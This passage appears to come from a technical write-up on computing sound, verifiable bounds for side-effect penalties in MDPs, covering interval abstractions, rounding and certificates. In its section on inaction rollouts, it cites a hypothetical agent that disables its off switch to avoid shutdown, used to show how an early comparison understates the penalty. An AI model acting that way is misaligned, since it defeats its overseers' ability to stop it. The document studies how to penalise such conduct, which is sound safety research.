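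Some groupings give very poor bounds. Grouping mendable vases with unmendable ones produces an interval that starts at 0, so the undiscounted bounds are 0 and 1. Grouping positions causes a similar problem. For example, an agent might walk towards the last block of a 100-cell corridor grouped into blocks of ten. Only the last cell of a block leads directly to the next block, so the interval for moving on is [0, 1]. In the worst case the agent never leaves the first block, and in the best case it advances one block per step. From the first cell at γ = 0.99, the bounds are 0 and 0.914, while the true value is 0.405. Keeping the agent's position exact and grouping the conditions of objects usually works better.

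### Keeping the agent's choice separate

An interval model can also lose information about which action suits which state. Suppose a porcelain vase and a glass vase need different adhesives. The right adhesive works with probability 0.2 and the wrong one never works. If a block contains both broken-vase states, each adhesive's success probability has the interval [0, 0.2]. The worst-case value is 0 because the model allows both adhesives to fail. But the agent can see which vase it has, so the true value is 0.952 in both states.

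Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, solve this problem by turning the abstraction into a two-player game. In each block, player 1 picks a member state, and player 2 then picks one of the actions available in that state. Player 2 represents the agent, and player 1 represents the uncertainty that grouping has created. For discounted reachability, the lower and upper values satisfy

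l(b) = γ · min over x in b of max over a of Σ_b′ p(b′|x,a) l(b′), and

u(b) = γ · max over x in b of max over a of Σ_b′ p(b′|x,a) u(b′).

In the game's lower bound, the agent chooses its action after learning the member state, whereas in the interval model it chooses before learning it. The game also rules out combinations of probabilities that no member has. Its bounds are therefore never looser than the interval model's for the same blocks. In the adhesive example, both bounds are exactly 0.952.

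Merging the two players into one loses this advantage. In an example by Kattenbelt and colleagues, the minimum probability of reaching a target is 0.15. The game gives bounds of 0 and 0.5, whereas an ordinary MDP that treats both kinds of choice alike gives 0 and 1.

An ordinary MDP is enough if only an upper bound is needed. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) uses one for systems with continuous random quantities, such as the length of a delay. In the MDP, an interval is drawn at random, and the policy then chooses any value inside it. This extra freedom cannot lower the maximum reachability. According to the paper, existing tools can solve MDPs with hundreds of millions of states.

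### Splitting blocks that are too coarse

If the bounds are too far apart, the program can split some blocks and solve the model again. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that a finer partition never loosens the game's bounds. Their program starts with three blocks (the initial states, the target and everything else) and repeats the process until the bounds at the initial states are close enough. They compare two rules for splitting:

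- The strategy-based rule looks at which member player 1 picks for the lower bound and which for the upper. If these differ, it separates the states that behave like the first, those that behave like the second, and the rest.
- The value-based rule finds all the members that attain the lower bound and all that attain the upper. It then splits the block into up to four parts, depending on whether a state belongs to one set, the other, both or neither.

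In the block with repair chances of 0.05 and 0.2, either rule separates the two states, and the bounds become exact. As long as the bounds differ anywhere, each rule splits at least one block, so the process always ends for a finite model. Neither rule separates bisimilar states, so if the program starts from a coarser partition, it never uses more than 40 blocks for the target with only the third of ten identical vases broken.

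The program reached a relative gap of at most 10^-4 on all of its benchmarks. These are the largest models in each family:

| Benchmark | States | Final blocks | Time with abstraction | PRISM on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf network setup | 2,092,513 | 855 | 3,300 s | 270 s |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 4,625 s | 90 s |
| CSMA/CD network | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 3,580 s | 134 s |
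| FireWire | 84,152 | 7,956 | 833 s | 25 s |
| Randomised consensus | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 34,133 s | 14,956 s |

The abstractions were much smaller than the full model, but PRISM was faster on the full model every time. On the Zeroconf model, the program spent 3,287 of its 3,300 seconds building abstractions, because this prototype first constructed the full model and then grouped its states. Later programs built the game directly from source code, without constructing the full model. Someone who already has an explicit model is likely to save time only by reusing the same blocks for many values.

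The published upper bounds may also be slightly too low, and therefore unsound, because the program computed both values from below with PRISM's ordinary stopping rule. Iterating from both above and below would fix this.

Relative reachability makes refinement take more computation because each target may need different blocks. Any partition is sound if the target has its own block, so a program can start from the blocks it used for the previous target and split off the new one. After each split, it can also reuse the old lower bounds as starting values. Kattenbelt and colleagues report that this reuse, together with skipping blocks whose lower and upper bounds were already equal, saved about 41,900 seconds on the consensus model, where the remaining numerical work took 12,300 seconds.

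Their splitting rules are meant to improve the bounds everywhere, and some splits did not improve them at the initial state. A side-effect penalty uses values only at the current and baseline states. A sensible alternative is to estimate the discounted number of times the agent would visit each block from those two states, multiply it by the disagreement between the block's members, and split the block with the largest product. Choosing splits this way cannot affect soundness.

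### Reaching a block and reaching a member

Solving the ten-vase model with 22 blocks and treating those blocks as the targets can make a penalty far too low. Suppose that repair is impossible, γ_r = 1, and the agent breaks the third vase when all ten were intact. The agent can no longer reach the half of all states in which the third vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. In the model with 22 blocks, only the two blocks with no broken vases become unreachable. Even if the program weights each block by its size, the computed penalty is about 0.001, because those two blocks contain only two of the 2,048 states.

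The error arises because the agent can still reach the block with one broken vase, but the only state it can reach in that block is the one where the third vase is broken. As with grouped targets, a block's reachability is only an upper bound on the reachability of each state in it, and reachability from the current state needs a lower bound.

There are two ways to get one. The program can make the target state y a block of its own, so that V_low bounds its reachability directly. Or, if every member of y's block can reach y with reachability at least m, it can use the lower bound for grouped targets:

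R(x;y) ≥ m · V_low(b),

where b is the block containing x and V_low refers to reaching y's block. The program has to compute m from a finer model, because the 22-block model contains no information about movement between members. In the example, m is 0, since an agent that has broken the third vase can't reach the state in which only the fifth is broken.

### Continuous systems

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so no finite list contains all its states. The usual approach is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as a block. The interval for moving between two cells must cover every point in the starting cell. Modelling a cell by its centre alone is not sound, because other points in the cell may behave differently.

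If the random disturbances have a continuous distribution, the targets also have to change, because the probability of hitting one exact state is normally zero. Relative reachability then has to average over cells instead of individual states, and its value depends on how the designer draws the cells.

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds interval models for three standard control problems in which a system must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. For a simple moving mass, a model with 441 cells guarantees success with probability at least 0.999 from the chosen starting point. The guaranteed probability is 0.991 for a car on a hill, with 50,400 cells, and 0.997 for a steered car, with 4,400 cells.

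In these three models, each abstract action stood for one exact control input. This is enough for a lower bound, because an agent with more inputs can only do better. An upper bound on reachability must cover every possible input, so each abstract action must stand for a range of them. Such ranges can make the lower bound much worse. In other versions of the steered-car model, slightly widening the ranges reduced the lower bound from 0.992 to 0.121. It therefore makes sense to use exact inputs for the lower bound and a separate model with ranges for the upper bound.

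Interval models of continuous systems also allow behaviour that the real system can't produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example where the random disturbance falls into one of five ranges, each with probability 1/5. One of these ranges always takes the system into cell 5 or cell 6, but which of the two depends on the exact state and disturbance. The lower bound on the probability of reaching each cell is therefore 0, and the interval model allows both probabilities to be 0, although they must sum to at least 1/5.

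Their alternative, a set-valued MDP, records that the system enters the pair of cells with probability 1/5 and leaves open which of the two it enters. To find the worst case, the program takes the lowest value among the possible cells for each range of disturbances, then averages these values using the known probabilities. They prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than those of the interval model with the same cells and disturbance ranges. The table shows the average distance between the lower and upper bounds in some of their tests:

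| System | Cells | Interval model | Set-valued model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 dimensions | 901 | 0.156 | 0.083 |
| Unicycle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| Unicycle, 3 dimensions, 37 disturbance ranges | 27,001 | 0.885 | 0.558 |
| Unicycle, 3 dimensions, 101 disturbance ranges | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 |
| Temperature control, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 |

These bounds apply to one computed controller, which is usually all that control engineers need. Another controller might do better, so the upper number is not an upper bound on reachability. Taking the best case over all actions would give a valid upper bound, but the gap between the lower and upper bounds would be at least as wide as the table shows.

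Even the gaps in the table are large for a side-effect penalty. If the current state and the baseline fall in the same cell, they have the same pair of bounds, so the upper bound on the loss for each target is the full gap between those bounds. In simulations, the true success rates were closer to the upper bounds than to the lower ones. For the three-dimensional unicycle with 101 disturbance ranges, the interval model's average bounds were 0.479 and 0.972, and the controller succeeded in 88 per cent of runs. Because a penalty uses the lower bound for the current state, it tends to overstate the damage.

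Finer cells help, but their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten cells along each of seven dimensions make 10 million cells, and each cell-action pair may need 10 million intervals. In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024) store separate intervals for each dimension, which would reduce the number per cell-action pair to 70 in this example. They tested the method on systems with up to seven dimensions. It applies when the transition probabilities are products of one factor per dimension, and it doesn't reduce the number of cells.

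These constructions all assume that the designer knows the system's equations. When the equations are unknown, Bahmani and colleagues build the intervals from sampled trajectories, which makes the guarantee itself probabilistic. For linear systems, they show that with enough samples every interval is either exactly zero or excludes zero, as the standard algorithms for undiscounted reachability require. For nonlinear systems, their method also needs a known limit on how quickly the dynamics can change between points.

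## Turning value bounds into a verdict on the penalty and checking it

A designer who sets a limit on a side-effect penalty wants to know whether an action stays within it. A program can determine this from bounds on reachabilities and Q-values only if it combines them correctly. The program that computed the bounds may also contain mistakes, which a second, simpler program can catch.

### Bounds on relative reachability

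Let L(x;y) and U(x;y) be sound lower and upper bounds on R(x;y). For a current state s, a baseline state s′ and a target y, the loss is largest when the baseline's reachability is as high as possible and the current state's is as low as possible. Therefore

max(L(s′;y) − U(s;y), 0) ≤ loss for y ≤ max(U(s′;y) − L(s;y), 0),

and averaging each side over all targets bounds the penalty.

Lower bounds alone can understate a loss. Value iteration from below gives a state the value 0 until it finds a route from there to the target. If the program stops before finding a route from either s or s′, it computes a loss of 0 for that target, even if the action has made the target permanently unreachable.

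If every reachability interval has width at most w, the penalty interval has width at most 2w. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, and neither replacing negative numbers with zero nor averaging can increase the result's width. If the baseline's reachabilities are exact, the penalty interval has width at most w.

### Met, violated or undecided

Comparing the penalty's bounds with a limit κ gives one of three verdicts:

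- The limit is met if the upper bound is at most κ.
- The limit is violated if the lower bound is above κ.
- Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

In the repair model with p in [0.05, 0.2] and γ_r = 0.99, R(C;A), written ρ here, lies in [0.832, 0.952]. The penalty for breaking the vase from A is (1+γ_r)(1−ρ)/4, which lies in [0.024, 0.084]. This interval contains values on both sides of the limit of 0.05, so the verdict is undecided. Each end of the interval is the exact penalty for an allowed value of p, so the designer can settle the verdict only by learning more about p. The penalty equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0904, so the designer has to find out whether p is above or below that value. If the true p is 0.12, this takes roughly 500 repair attempts at 95 per cent confidence.

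When computation error is the cause, more sweeps usually produce a verdict. But if the penalty exactly equals the limit, the bounds may approach it from both sides forever, so the program needs a cap on the number of sweeps. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) compares reachability probabilities with one another, and its algorithm may return "inconclusive" when it works with approximate bounds. When Hartmanns examined PRISM, Storm and mcsta, however, none of them appeared to check whether the computed interval contained the threshold in the user's query.

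A designer who wants a guarantee has to treat an undecided action as forbidden. By contrast, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of an attainable-utility-style penalty after each observed loss. This controls the long-run rate of bad outcomes but doesn't bound the penalty of any single action.

### Absolute differences and the scale term

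The attainable utility penalty also counts gains, so each auxiliary reward needs all four bounds. Suppose Q(s,a) lies in [l, u] and Q(s,∅), the value of the no-op, lies in [l₀, u₀]. The absolute difference is at most the larger of u₀ − l and u − l₀. Its lower bound is 0 if the intervals overlap and the distance between them otherwise. Adding these bounds over all rewards gives bounds on the unscaled penalty.

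To bound the scaled penalty, a program can divide the penalty's upper bound by the scale's lower bound, and the penalty's lower bound by the scale's upper bound. This is sound as long as the scale's lower bound is positive. If it is 0, there is no finite upper bound. The scale's lower bound will often be 0 when the designer uses the penalty of a mild action as the scale, because the intervals for a mild action and the no-op tend to overlap.

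Dividing in this way is also wasteful when the scale is Σ_i Q_i(s,∅), because the same Q-values appear above and below the line. With a single reward, the scaled penalty is |Q(s,a)/Q(s,∅) − 1|, which is at most the larger of 1 − l/u₀ and u/l₀ − 1. With several rewards, the program can avoid the division. The scaled penalty is at most κ exactly when

Σ_i (|Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| − κ · Q_i(s,∅)) ≤ 0.

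For κ ≤ 1, each term is at most the larger of (1−κ)u₀ − l and u − (1+κ)l₀. If these maxima add up to 0 or less, the limit is met.

For example, suppose the agent walks from C to D under the reward of 1 per step for an intact vase. The Q-value is 98.01ρ for walking and 99ρ for the no-op. With p in [0.05, 0.2], dividing the bounds separately gives an upper bound of 0.154 on the scaled penalty, and using the ratio gives 0.135. The true scaled penalty is 0.01 for every p, because ρ cancels. Both bounds are too loose because the methods allow ρ to take different values in the numerator and denominator.

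### The tail of an inaction rollout

A program that keeps only the first K terms of the rollout sum (1−γ) Σ_k γ^k V(s_k) omits terms with a total weight of γ^K. Reachabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the omitted terms sum to between 0 and γ^K. The program should add γ^K to the baseline's upper bound and nothing to the current state's lower bound, which raises the upper bound on each loss by at most γ^K. To keep this increase below 0.005 at γ = 0.99, the rollout must run for 528 no-ops.

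Two shortcuts often make such long rollouts unnecessary. If the no-op no longer changes the state after K steps, the tail equals γ^K · V(s_K). If the no-op is deterministic and the rollouts from the current state and the baseline reach the same state at the same step, all later terms cancel.

In Turner and colleagues' definition, planning agents instead follow the no-op until step 9 and compare attainable values there, so there is no tail to bound. But a comparison made too early misses delayed effects, and so does a sound bound on the resulting penalty. They give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is still on. After a single no-op, the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it immediately has a penalty of only 1. Comparing after the shutdown gives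 a penalty of 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

### When both values depend on the same probability

Losing the link between the two values can change a verdict. For example, the agent again walks from C to D, now under relative reachability with C as the baseline. Every route from D to A or B passes through C, so each target becomes exactly one per cent less reachable, whatever p is.

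| Target | True loss, p in [0.05, 0.2] | Loss from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0083 to 0.0095 | 0 to 0.128 |
| B | 0.0082 to 0.0094 | 0 to 0.127 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty (average) | 0.0066 to 0.0072 | 0.0025 to 0.066 |

The true penalty is far below the limit of 0.05, but the separate bounds on the baseline and the current state are too loose to confirm this. The upper bound on the penalty uses a repair success rate of 20 per cent for the baseline and 5 per cent for the current state, but no allowed model has both rates. Doing nothing in C leaves the current state identical to the baseline, so the penalty is 0, yet the upper bound is still 0.060.

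*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes the same problem for a company that wants to replace its current policy with a better one. The standard test accepts a new policy if its worst-case return is at least the current policy's best-case return. When the model is uncertain enough, the current policy fails this test even when compared with itself. In one example, the new policy earns 11 in one allowed model and −9 in the other, while the current policy earns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both models, but the test compares −9 with 10 and rejects it.

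They propose choosing the transition probabilities once, for both values. For relative reachability, this means computing

max over P of (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R_P(s′;y) − R_P(s;y), 0),

where P runs over the allowed models and R_P is reachability under P. This is the true worst-case penalty. It also preserves links between targets, since the worst probabilities for one target may not be the worst for another.

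### Why the joint problem is hard

Petrik and colleagues prove that the joint problem for two policies is NP-hard, even when both policies are fixed and only the transition probabilities remain to be chosen, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The proof encodes satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is true. A clause is a statement such as "a or b or not c".

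A similar construction shows that the joint problem is NP-hard for relative reachability, even with independent intervals, a single target and no discounting. For each variable a, the model has one state for "a" and one for "not a". Each of these states leads to the target with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise to a dead end. The baseline leads to a clause chosen at random, where the agent picks one of the clause's terms and moves to that term's state. The current state leads to a variable chosen at random, and from there to the state for "a" with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise to the state for "not a".

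The loss is 1 only if the target is certain from the baseline and impossible from the current state. The target is certain from the baseline only if every clause contains a term whose state leads to the target with probability 1. It is impossible from the current state only if "a" and "not a" do not both have a positive probability of leading to it. Probabilities that meet both conditions give a truth assignment that satisfies every clause, and any such assignment gives probabilities that meet both conditions. A fast algorithm for the worst-case loss would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

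Petrik and colleagues show that their problem can be solved in polynomial time if the transition probabilities under the current policy are known exactly, because one of the two values is then constant. Breaking the vase from A is a similar case, because none of the baseline's reachabilities depends on p. The separate bounds of 0.024 and 0.084 are therefore the true extremes.

The problem also becomes easier if the probabilities may change from step to step. Gerlach and colleagues study Markov chains (models in which the agent has no choices left) with interval probabilities. If the probabilities may depend on the history, the least favourable ones can differ according to where the run began, so an algorithm can optimise the two reachability probabilities separately without losing precision. In the example of walking from C to D, the range from 0.0025 to 0.066 would then be exact. The narrower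 range from 0.0066 to 0.0072 is correct only if the same fixed p applies in both futures.

### Sound shortcuts

Petrik and colleagues also give an approximate algorithm that treats the transition probabilities of the current policy's actions as exact. It performed well in their experiments, but a designer can't rely on it for a guaranteed verdict on a penalty, because ignoring uncertainty in those probabilities can make a bound too low.

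Two other methods are sound. The first uses the earlier inequality R(s;y) ≥ R(s;s′) · R(s′;y), which holds for any fixed probabilities. It follows that

loss for y ≤ (1 − L(s;s′)) · U(s′;y).

For each target, the program can take the smaller of this bound and the separate one. When the agent walks from C to D, L(D;C) is 0.99 whatever p is, so the bounds for A and B fall to 0.0095 and 0.0094. The penalty's upper bound falls from 0.066 to 0.0072, which is the true maximum, and the limit is met. This works well for actions that the agent can reliably undo, and it gives the correct penalty of 0 for doing nothing. It doesn't help with breaking the vase, because the way back is the uncertain repair.

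The second method splits the interval for p and bounds the penalty separately on each part. The larger upper bound holds for the whole interval. For walking from C to D, the upper bound is 0.045 if p is in [0.05, 0.1] and 0.029 if p is in [0.1, 0.2]. Both are below 0.05, so one split is enough to reach the verdict. If many states share the same p, splitting also partly enforces this, because they must all take their value from the same part of the interval. But halving the intervals of twenty independent probabilities creates about a million models to check.

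### Which targets to refine first

The two definite verdicts need different amounts of work. For a verdict of "met", the program needs an upper bound on the loss for every target. For "violated", it needs only enough targets for their lower bounds to add up to more than κ|S|, which is 500 in a model with 10,000 states and a limit of 0.05. A sensible order for discounted reachability is:

1. Run value iteration for one target, the baseline state s′. This gives L(s;s′).
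2. Search forward from s′ for the number of steps d to each target. No run can arrive sooner, so U(s′;y) can start at γ_r^d.
3. Search forward from s using only actions with certain outcomes. If such a route to y takes d steps, L(s;y) can start at γ_r^d.
4. Combine these bounds for every target, using the smaller of the two upper bounds on each loss. Drop all targets whose loss is certainly 0.
5. If the verdict is still undecided, run value iteration for the target with the widest loss interval, and continue until either sum settles the verdict.

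If p = 0.1 is known exactly, the first four steps of the procedure are enough to decide whether the penalty for breaking the vase is within the limit. Value iteration gives R(C;A) = 0.908, so the loss is at most 0.092 for A and 0.091 for B. The loss is 0 for C because the agent is already there, and 0 for D because D is one certain step from C but two steps from A. The upper bound on the penalty is therefore 0.0456, so value iteration for one of the four targets is enough to show that the penalty is within the limit.

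With interval probabilities, the program should rank targets by computation error alone, because more sweeps can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the intervals. If the computation error is already small for every target, the remaining options are to split intervals or collect data.

### Rounding errors

Ordinary floating-point numbers store about 16 significant digits, and computers round the result of every operation to the nearest number they can store. This rounding can put the bounds slightly on the wrong side of the true value.

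For discounted values, the rounding error is tiny. With three successors per action and values of at most 1, an update involves about ten roundings, each with an error of roughly 10^-16. Discounting limits the accumulated error to one update's error divided by 1−γ, or about 10^-13 at γ = 0.99. Widening each bound by 10^-12 is therefore enough, and the verdict will be correct for any penalty that differs from its limit by more than a few times 10^-12.

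No such cap applies without discounting, and some limits leave no room for error. If a designer forbids any undiscounted loss, the program has to distinguish a reachability of 1 from 1 − 10^-18, which round to the same number. In Hartmanns's earlier example, where the probability exceeds 0.5 by 10^-18, PRISM's interval iteration gave the right answer when the requested tolerance was 10^-11 or larger, but not when it was smaller.

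Directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, prevents this if it covers the whole calculation:

- A probability such as 1/10 has no exact floating-point form, so the program stores it twice, rounded down and rounded up.
- When the program computes an upper bound on a loss, it rounds the subtraction U(s′;y) − L(s;y) up, and likewise the sum over targets and the division by |S|.
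- The lower bound on the penalty needs the opposite direction throughout.

With directed rounding, all of Hartmanns's versions of interval iteration returned "unknown" for the example. This is the correct result, because double-precision numbers aren't precise enough to decide it.

Directed rounding can also keep the bounds from meeting. Once every update rounds back to the previous value, the bounds stop changing, so the program has to detect this and return the wider interval. Values can get stuck even with ordinary rounding. In a 2020 tool competition, mcsta ran value iteration until the values stopped changing, and on nine of 44 instances the result was further from the true value than the requested tolerance.

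The slowdown from directed rounding depends on the processor. On an Intel laptop, directed rounding roughly doubled the running time with older instructions, because the program kept switching the rounding mode. Updating all the lower bounds before the upper bounds reduced this to two switches per sweep. With the newer AVX-512 instructions, each of which specifies its own rounding direction, there was almost no slowdown. According to Hartmanns, Java, C# and Python don't let programmers choose the rounding direction. In these languages, the practical alternative is to widen the bounds or use exact fractions.

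### A formally verified solver

Directed rounding doesn't protect against programming errors. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, address these with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that uses a small core program to check every step of the proofs people write. They proved that interval iteration is correct, then refined the algorithm into low-level code, proving each refinement step correct. Their final theorem is that the code, which uses directed rounding, returns arrays that enclose the true reachability probability of every state.

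The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bounds are close together. Kohlen and colleagues proved convergence only for exact arithmetic, so the floating-point program caps the number of sweeps. In practice, it converged to within 10^-6 on all 49 benchmark instances, which had between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as the two unverified versions in mcsta, one of which also used directed rounding.

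The proof also assumes that the program receives the right model, but the code that reads the model, converts its probabilities and collapses its end components is unverified. Bugs in this last step probably caused some of mcsta's wrong results in the earlier comparison of model checkers. Users who want discounted reachability can avoid collapsing end components by modelling the discount factor as a random shutdown.

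The verified solver handles reachability but not auxiliary rewards. Earlier verified programs compute discounted rewards, but they use exact arithmetic and are much slower than ordinary floating-point tools.

### Certificates

A designer can also check each result instead of verifying the solver. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, define certificates for upper and lower bounds and provide a checker that they verified in Isabelle/HOL. Rounding errors in the solver can make a certificate invalid, but the checker uses exact fractions, so these errors can't lead it to accept a false bound.

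The certificate for an upper bound is a vector v with one claimed value per state, and the checker applies the earlier test Tv ≤ v.

Lower bounds on undiscounted reachability need more, because end components can let false values pass the test Tv ≥ v. The certificate therefore includes a second number r for each state, which acts as a distance to the target. The checker confirms that:

1. No value in v falls after one update.
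2. Every state outside the target has an r at least 1 higher than that of some successor, under an action that doesn't lower the expected value of v.
3. Every state with a positive value has a finite r.

An agent that follows these actions always has some chance of getting closer to the target, so it can't put off arriving for ever.

In the earlier state, the agent may wait, or gamble with a 50 per cent chance of reaching the target. If a faulty solver claims a value of 1, waiting preserves this value but gambling doesn't, so the second condition allows only waiting. It then requires r ≥ 1 + r, which no finite number satisfies, and the checker rejects the claim. For the correct value of 0.5, gambling is allowed and can lead directly to the target, so r = 1 works. Kohlen and colleagues point out that a simpler certificate, based on value updates alone, would need separate evidence that the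 program had collapsed the end components correctly. The numbers r make that evidence unnecessary.

Ordinary interval iteration often produces invalid certificates, because rounding leaves some values just short of the required inequalities. Chatterjee and colleagues found two remedies, directed rounding and smoothing. Smoothing mixes each new value with a share of the old one, so that the bounds keep moving steadily and small rounding errors matter less. The best version used both remedies, with a 5 per cent share of the old value. Policy iteration in exact arithmetic always gives valid certificates if it finishes.

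With these two methods, they certified correct results for 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an uncertified run with exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than ten million. The verified checker took a few seconds for up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million, much of it spent reading the files. The certificates also exposed bugs in the researchers' own code while they were writing it.

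The published certificates cover models with known probabilities, but the same one-update test works for discounted values in an interval MDP if the checker uses the best-case probabilities for upper bounds and the worst-case ones for lower bounds. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau et al., 2025) develops certificates for policies that must meet several requirements at once. Relative reachability doesn't need such certificates, because it allows a different policy for each target.

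### One certificate per target

If a certificate takes a minute to produce and five seconds to check, certifying attainable utility for thirty auxiliary rewards in a model with 100,000 states takes about half an hour. Relative reachability in the same model needs 100,000 certificates, which would take about 75 days. Each discounted auxiliary reward fits the published certificate format if the random shutdown is the target and the reward accumulates until then.

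Producing the certificates takes most of this time. Checking them takes only one update of both vectors per target. In the stochastic model with 10,000 states, each update takes 240,000 multiplications, so all targets together take 2.4 × 10^9, about 1,400 times fewer than computing both bounds to an accuracy of 10^-6. Even if exact fractions make each multiplication a hundred times slower, the check takes about four minutes at a billion ordinary multiplications a second. The certificates would fill 1.6 gigabytes, so the checker should read the model once and then load the vectors one target at a time. It also has to recompute the penalty and compare it with the limit, which adds little work.

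A verdict may need far fewer certificates, because the penalty is at most 1 − R(s;s′). For walking from C to D, one certificate for the target C is enough. It gives lower bounds of 0, 0, 1 and 0.99 for A, B, C and D. The checker confirms that walking from D to C gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the bounds of 0 for A and B need no support. This proves that the penalty is at most 0.01, within the limit of 0.05. The proof doesn't use p, the chance of a successful repair, so it holds however poorly the designer knows p.
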